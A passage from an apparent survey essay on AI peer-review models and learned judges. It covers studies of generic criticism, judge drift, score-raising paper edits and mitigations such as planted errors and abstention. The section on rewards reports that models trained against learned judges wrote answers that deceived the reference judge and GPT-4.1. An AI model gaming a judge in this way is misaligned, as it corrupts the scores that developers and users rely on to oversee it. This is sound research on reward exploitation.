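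A model that writes reviews can take a different shortcut and produce criticism that would suit almost any paper. In *PRISM*, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in reviews of 600 papers from three conferences. They tested three systems fine-tuned on reviews (SEA-E, CycleReviewer and DeepReview) and two that they class as prompted (TreeReview and Reviewer2). In *Beyond Imitation*, however, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) describe Reviewer2 as fine-tuned.

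PRISM measures qualities of each review, such as how many of the paper's known serious flaws it mentions and whether earlier research supports its remarks on novelty. It does not measure the ratings that AI reviewers gave the papers. On a scale from 0 to 1, human reviews of rejected papers scored 0.049 higher for finding serious flaws than human reviews of accepted papers, but 0.051 lower on novelty. Across all measures for the five AI systems, the only significant difference was that DeepReview was slightly better at putting serious flaws first when it reviewed accepted papers than when it reviewed rejected ones.

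Phan and colleagues treat this as their strongest evidence that AI reviewers fall short of human judgement, but there are reasons for doubt:

- The committees used the human reviews to make their decisions, so those reviews would be related to the decisions even if they were wrong.
- The AI systems' scores varied more from paper to paper. If the reported spreads are standard deviations across papers, a difference of 0.049 would be about 3.6 standard errors for the human reviews but only about 1.9 for a typical AI system, so the test could easily miss it.
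- Ratings can separate papers when these measures don't. In the study of confident wording, Claude Sonnet 4.6's ratings of the original papers predicted acceptance with an AUC of 0.71.

PRISM's result is still a reason to check whether a system's criticisms depend on the paper it is reviewing. SEA-E, for instance, called the work novel in 83 percent of its remarks on novelty, compared with 62 percent for human reviewers.

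### Old judges and new answers

A cue that separates good work from bad may stop working when the work changes. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, using judges that choose between a correct and an incorrect answer to a mathematics problem. The judges learned from verified answers, not human opinions, so any loss of accuracy is not due to noisy labels.

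The researchers produced nine judges by training each of three models in three ways, using answers from older models that solved 17 to 26 percent of the problems. They then tested the judges on answers from mostly newer models that solved 42 to 50 percent. All nine did worse on the stronger models' answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. A review model could face the same problem when authors begin to write with better AI tools, even if nobody is trying to mislead it.

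The judges were often less accurate on new problems than on new answers to problems from their training data, by up to 10.2 points. Nearly every submission a review model receives is a new problem.

### Revising a paper to please the reviewer

In *Review Arcade*, Hatzel and colleagues had a prompted 35-billion-parameter model review 984 papers, edit them in response to its own reviews, and repeat this ten times. In the most restrictive setting, which allowed only cosmetic edits, scores had risen for 36 percent of the papers and fallen for 22 percent by the end.

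The 36 percent overstates the effect, because AI reviewers' scores often change even when the paper does not. When the model reviewed unedited papers repeatedly, 27 percent of the scores rose and 28 percent fell. Cosmetic editing raised the average score by 0.20 standard deviations, conventionally a small effect. The increase was larger, at 0.32 standard deviations, for rejected papers, whose authors have the most to gain.

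Allowing changes to the substance, even dishonest ones, raised scores less on average than cosmetic editing did. Hatzel and colleagues suggest that such changes may have introduced inconsistencies that lowered the score in the next review. Baumann and colleagues had reported that their editing prompt increased scores substantially. Hatzel and colleagues tested a version of it without the instructions that could lead to changes of substance, and found no significant effect.

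The same model wrote and reviewed the edits, and nobody tested whether the higher scores carry over to other AI reviewers or to people. Some edits may also have made the papers clearer, which would partly justify a higher score. The results show that a score can rise without new research, but they do not measure how much of the rise a careful human reader would call unjustified.

### Why a reward is harder than advice

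A review model that gives useful advice may still be a poor training reward. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is worthless but gets a higher score than any sound answer. A reader who uses the model to check a single answer has a 0.1 percent chance of encountering this error. A program that generates 1,000 answers and keeps the highest-scoring one has a 63 percent chance of keeping a worthless one. With 10,000 answers, this is almost certain.

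Reinforcement learning makes the problem worse, because it makes high-scoring answers more common in the next round. A rare error can therefore grow until it dominates the results. The review model's average accuracy on ordinary work gives little warning, since the training moves away from ordinary work. A reader can also disregard advice that makes no sense, whereas a training program follows the score. (The phrase "can you", which spread to most of PaperCritic's review points during training, may be a mild example.)

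In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when a model trains against a learned judge. They trained smaller judges on scores from a large open model, which served as the reference judge, so none of the labels came from people. They then used the smaller judges to reward other models during training to answer general requests.

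When the training judge scored answers without reasoning first, its scores kept rising while the reference judge's scores began to fall. When the training judge reasoned first, the trained models also got high scores from the reference judge, but they did so by writing answers that deceived it, even though the researchers had added safeguards to the judges' instructions. The same kind of answer deceived GPT-4.1, the default judge in a public benchmark. On that benchmark, an 8-billion-parameter model won around 90 percent of creative-writing comparisons with Gemini 2.0 Flash, a much stronger model.

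A second AI judge can expose exploitation in some cases and miss it in others. Ordinary accuracy tests were also a poor guide to how a judge would affect the models it trained. After training, the two types of judge differed much less in their agreement with the reference judge, but their effects on those models were very different. Liu and colleagues started with labels from a single consistent judge. Noisy human labels would probably leave more errors to exploit, though the experiment didn't test this.

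### Hiding names, layout and style

In the example with polished and plain papers, hiding polish completely from the model would solve the problem. Across both styles, reviewers accept 62.5 percent of good papers and 37.5 percent of bad ones. If the model couldn't detect polish, the reviewers' bias would act as random error, and with enough data the model would judge every paper correctly.

In practice, other features may indicate whether a paper is polished. Suppose 90 percent of theoretical papers are plain. Reviewers would then accept only 48.5 percent of good theoretical papers, and a model given the topic but not the style would learn to reject them.

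Names and layout are the easiest cues to remove, as Konan and colleagues did for PaperScorer, but length, topic and wording remain. A trainer could have a language model rewrite every paper in the same style, but the cautious rewrites suggest that changing the style can slightly alter a paper's claims.

### Planting known errors

Tests based on human reviews reward a model for resembling reviewers, including in their biases. If researchers insert an error into a paper themselves, they know the right answer without asking reviewers. They can also leave the length and most of the wording unchanged, which makes those features less useful to the model as shortcuts.

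Tests that plant errors in papers have to count false alarms, because a model that criticised every sentence would find every planted error. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) inserted 357 errors into papers on astrophysics and machine learning, and had the systems review a clean copy of each paper as well. Each altered copy contained about four errors, so that it stayed close to a typical real paper.

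Some errors also matter more than others. Teo and colleagues inserted 1,164 contradictions into versions of 257 conference papers and used a map of each paper's claims and evidence to estimate how serious each contradiction was. AI reviewers found a smaller share of the contradictions that were further from the main claims, which suggests that the map captured at least some real differences in seriousness.

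Good planted errors are hard to make. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) put 100 errors into ten psychology papers, but general-purpose models found the first set too easily. Making harder errors required deleting information whose absence a careful reader would notice. The test also doesn't count false alarms. Human raters judged that 34 percent of a sample of Teo and colleagues' contradictions fit poorly with the surrounding sentences, which could help a model find them without understanding the research. Ebadian and colleagues estimate that 86 percent of their pairs are valid, so about one in seven may have an unreliable answer.

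Planted errors are best for testing whether a model detects a flaw that someone knew how to insert. They can't test whether it recognises an important idea, or a mistake that nobody in the field has thought of. Testing with planted errors also only measures the problem. A trainer could also train the model on them, but it might learn to recognise signs of editing instead of bad research.

### Small sets of verified labels

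A few reliable labels can correct a bias that the trainer already suspects. In the opening example, a well-trained model gives good polished papers an 80 percent chance of acceptance and bad polished ones 55 percent. For plain papers, the figures are 45 and 20 percent. Within each style, the model scores good papers above bad ones, so the trainer could use verified labels to set a cut-off of about 70 percent for polished papers and about 30 percent for plain ones. This would make every verdict right without retraining the model.

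Small biases are much harder to detect. Suppose a model accepts 30 percent of bad polished papers and 20 percent of bad plain ones. A study would need roughly 300 verified papers of each kind to have an 80 percent chance of finding a significant difference. Verification is also possible only for some questions. An expert can establish that a proof has a gap, but has no comparable way to establish whether the theorem was worth proving.

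When a review model is used as a reward, people should also verify some of the highest-scoring outputs from the training run, since successful exploits are concentrated there and might not appear in a sample of ordinary work.

### Retraining on recent work

Singh and colleagues found that retraining on the newer models' answers improved all nine judges on those answers, by 0.3 to 7.6 points. The size of the gain depended heavily on the training method. One 8-billion-parameter judge trained with supervised fine-tuning lost 4.1 points on the newer answers, and retraining recovered only 0.3, probably because the newer answers were harder to judge. The same model trained with DPO lost 5.5 points but gained 7.0 from retraining, so the old training data seems to have been the main problem.

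Continuing to train the old judge on newer answers also reduced the loss in all three models where the researchers tried it. This approach could suit a conference that wants to update its review model each year without training it again from the start.

Retraining keeps a model up to date with new work and standards, but new verdicts can contain the same biases as old ones. They may also contain the biases of AI reviewers, which wrote about a fifth of ICLR's reviews in 2026. If these reviews influence decisions, a model trained on those decisions partly learns the preferences of other AI models. Authors who tailor their papers to AI reviewers would strengthen this effect.

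### Abstaining when confidence is low

A review model can pass uncertain cases to a person, and PaperScorer was more accurate on the papers where it was most confident. Passing on uncertain cases works for borderline papers and weak biases. In the opening example, a model that did this whenever its confidence was below 60 percent would send all the bad polished papers and all the good plain ones to a person, and would be right about the rest. But half of all papers would need a human decision.

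A strong bias produces confident mistakes. If reviewers accepted 75 percent of bad polished papers, the model would accept them with 75 percent confidence and never escalate them. Exploitation has the same effect, because work optimised for a high score will usually get a confident verdict.

A prompted model's stated confidence may be useless for this purpose. In Ebadian and colleagues' test, Gemini 3.1 Pro reported high confidence on every pair but was often wrong. Several other models reported lower confidence when the sound proposal came second, even on pairs where they chose correctly in both orders. Confidence calculated from the model's probabilities and checked against known outcomes is safer. But if those outcomes are human verdicts, a model can be perfectly calibrated and still reproduce the reviewers' bias.
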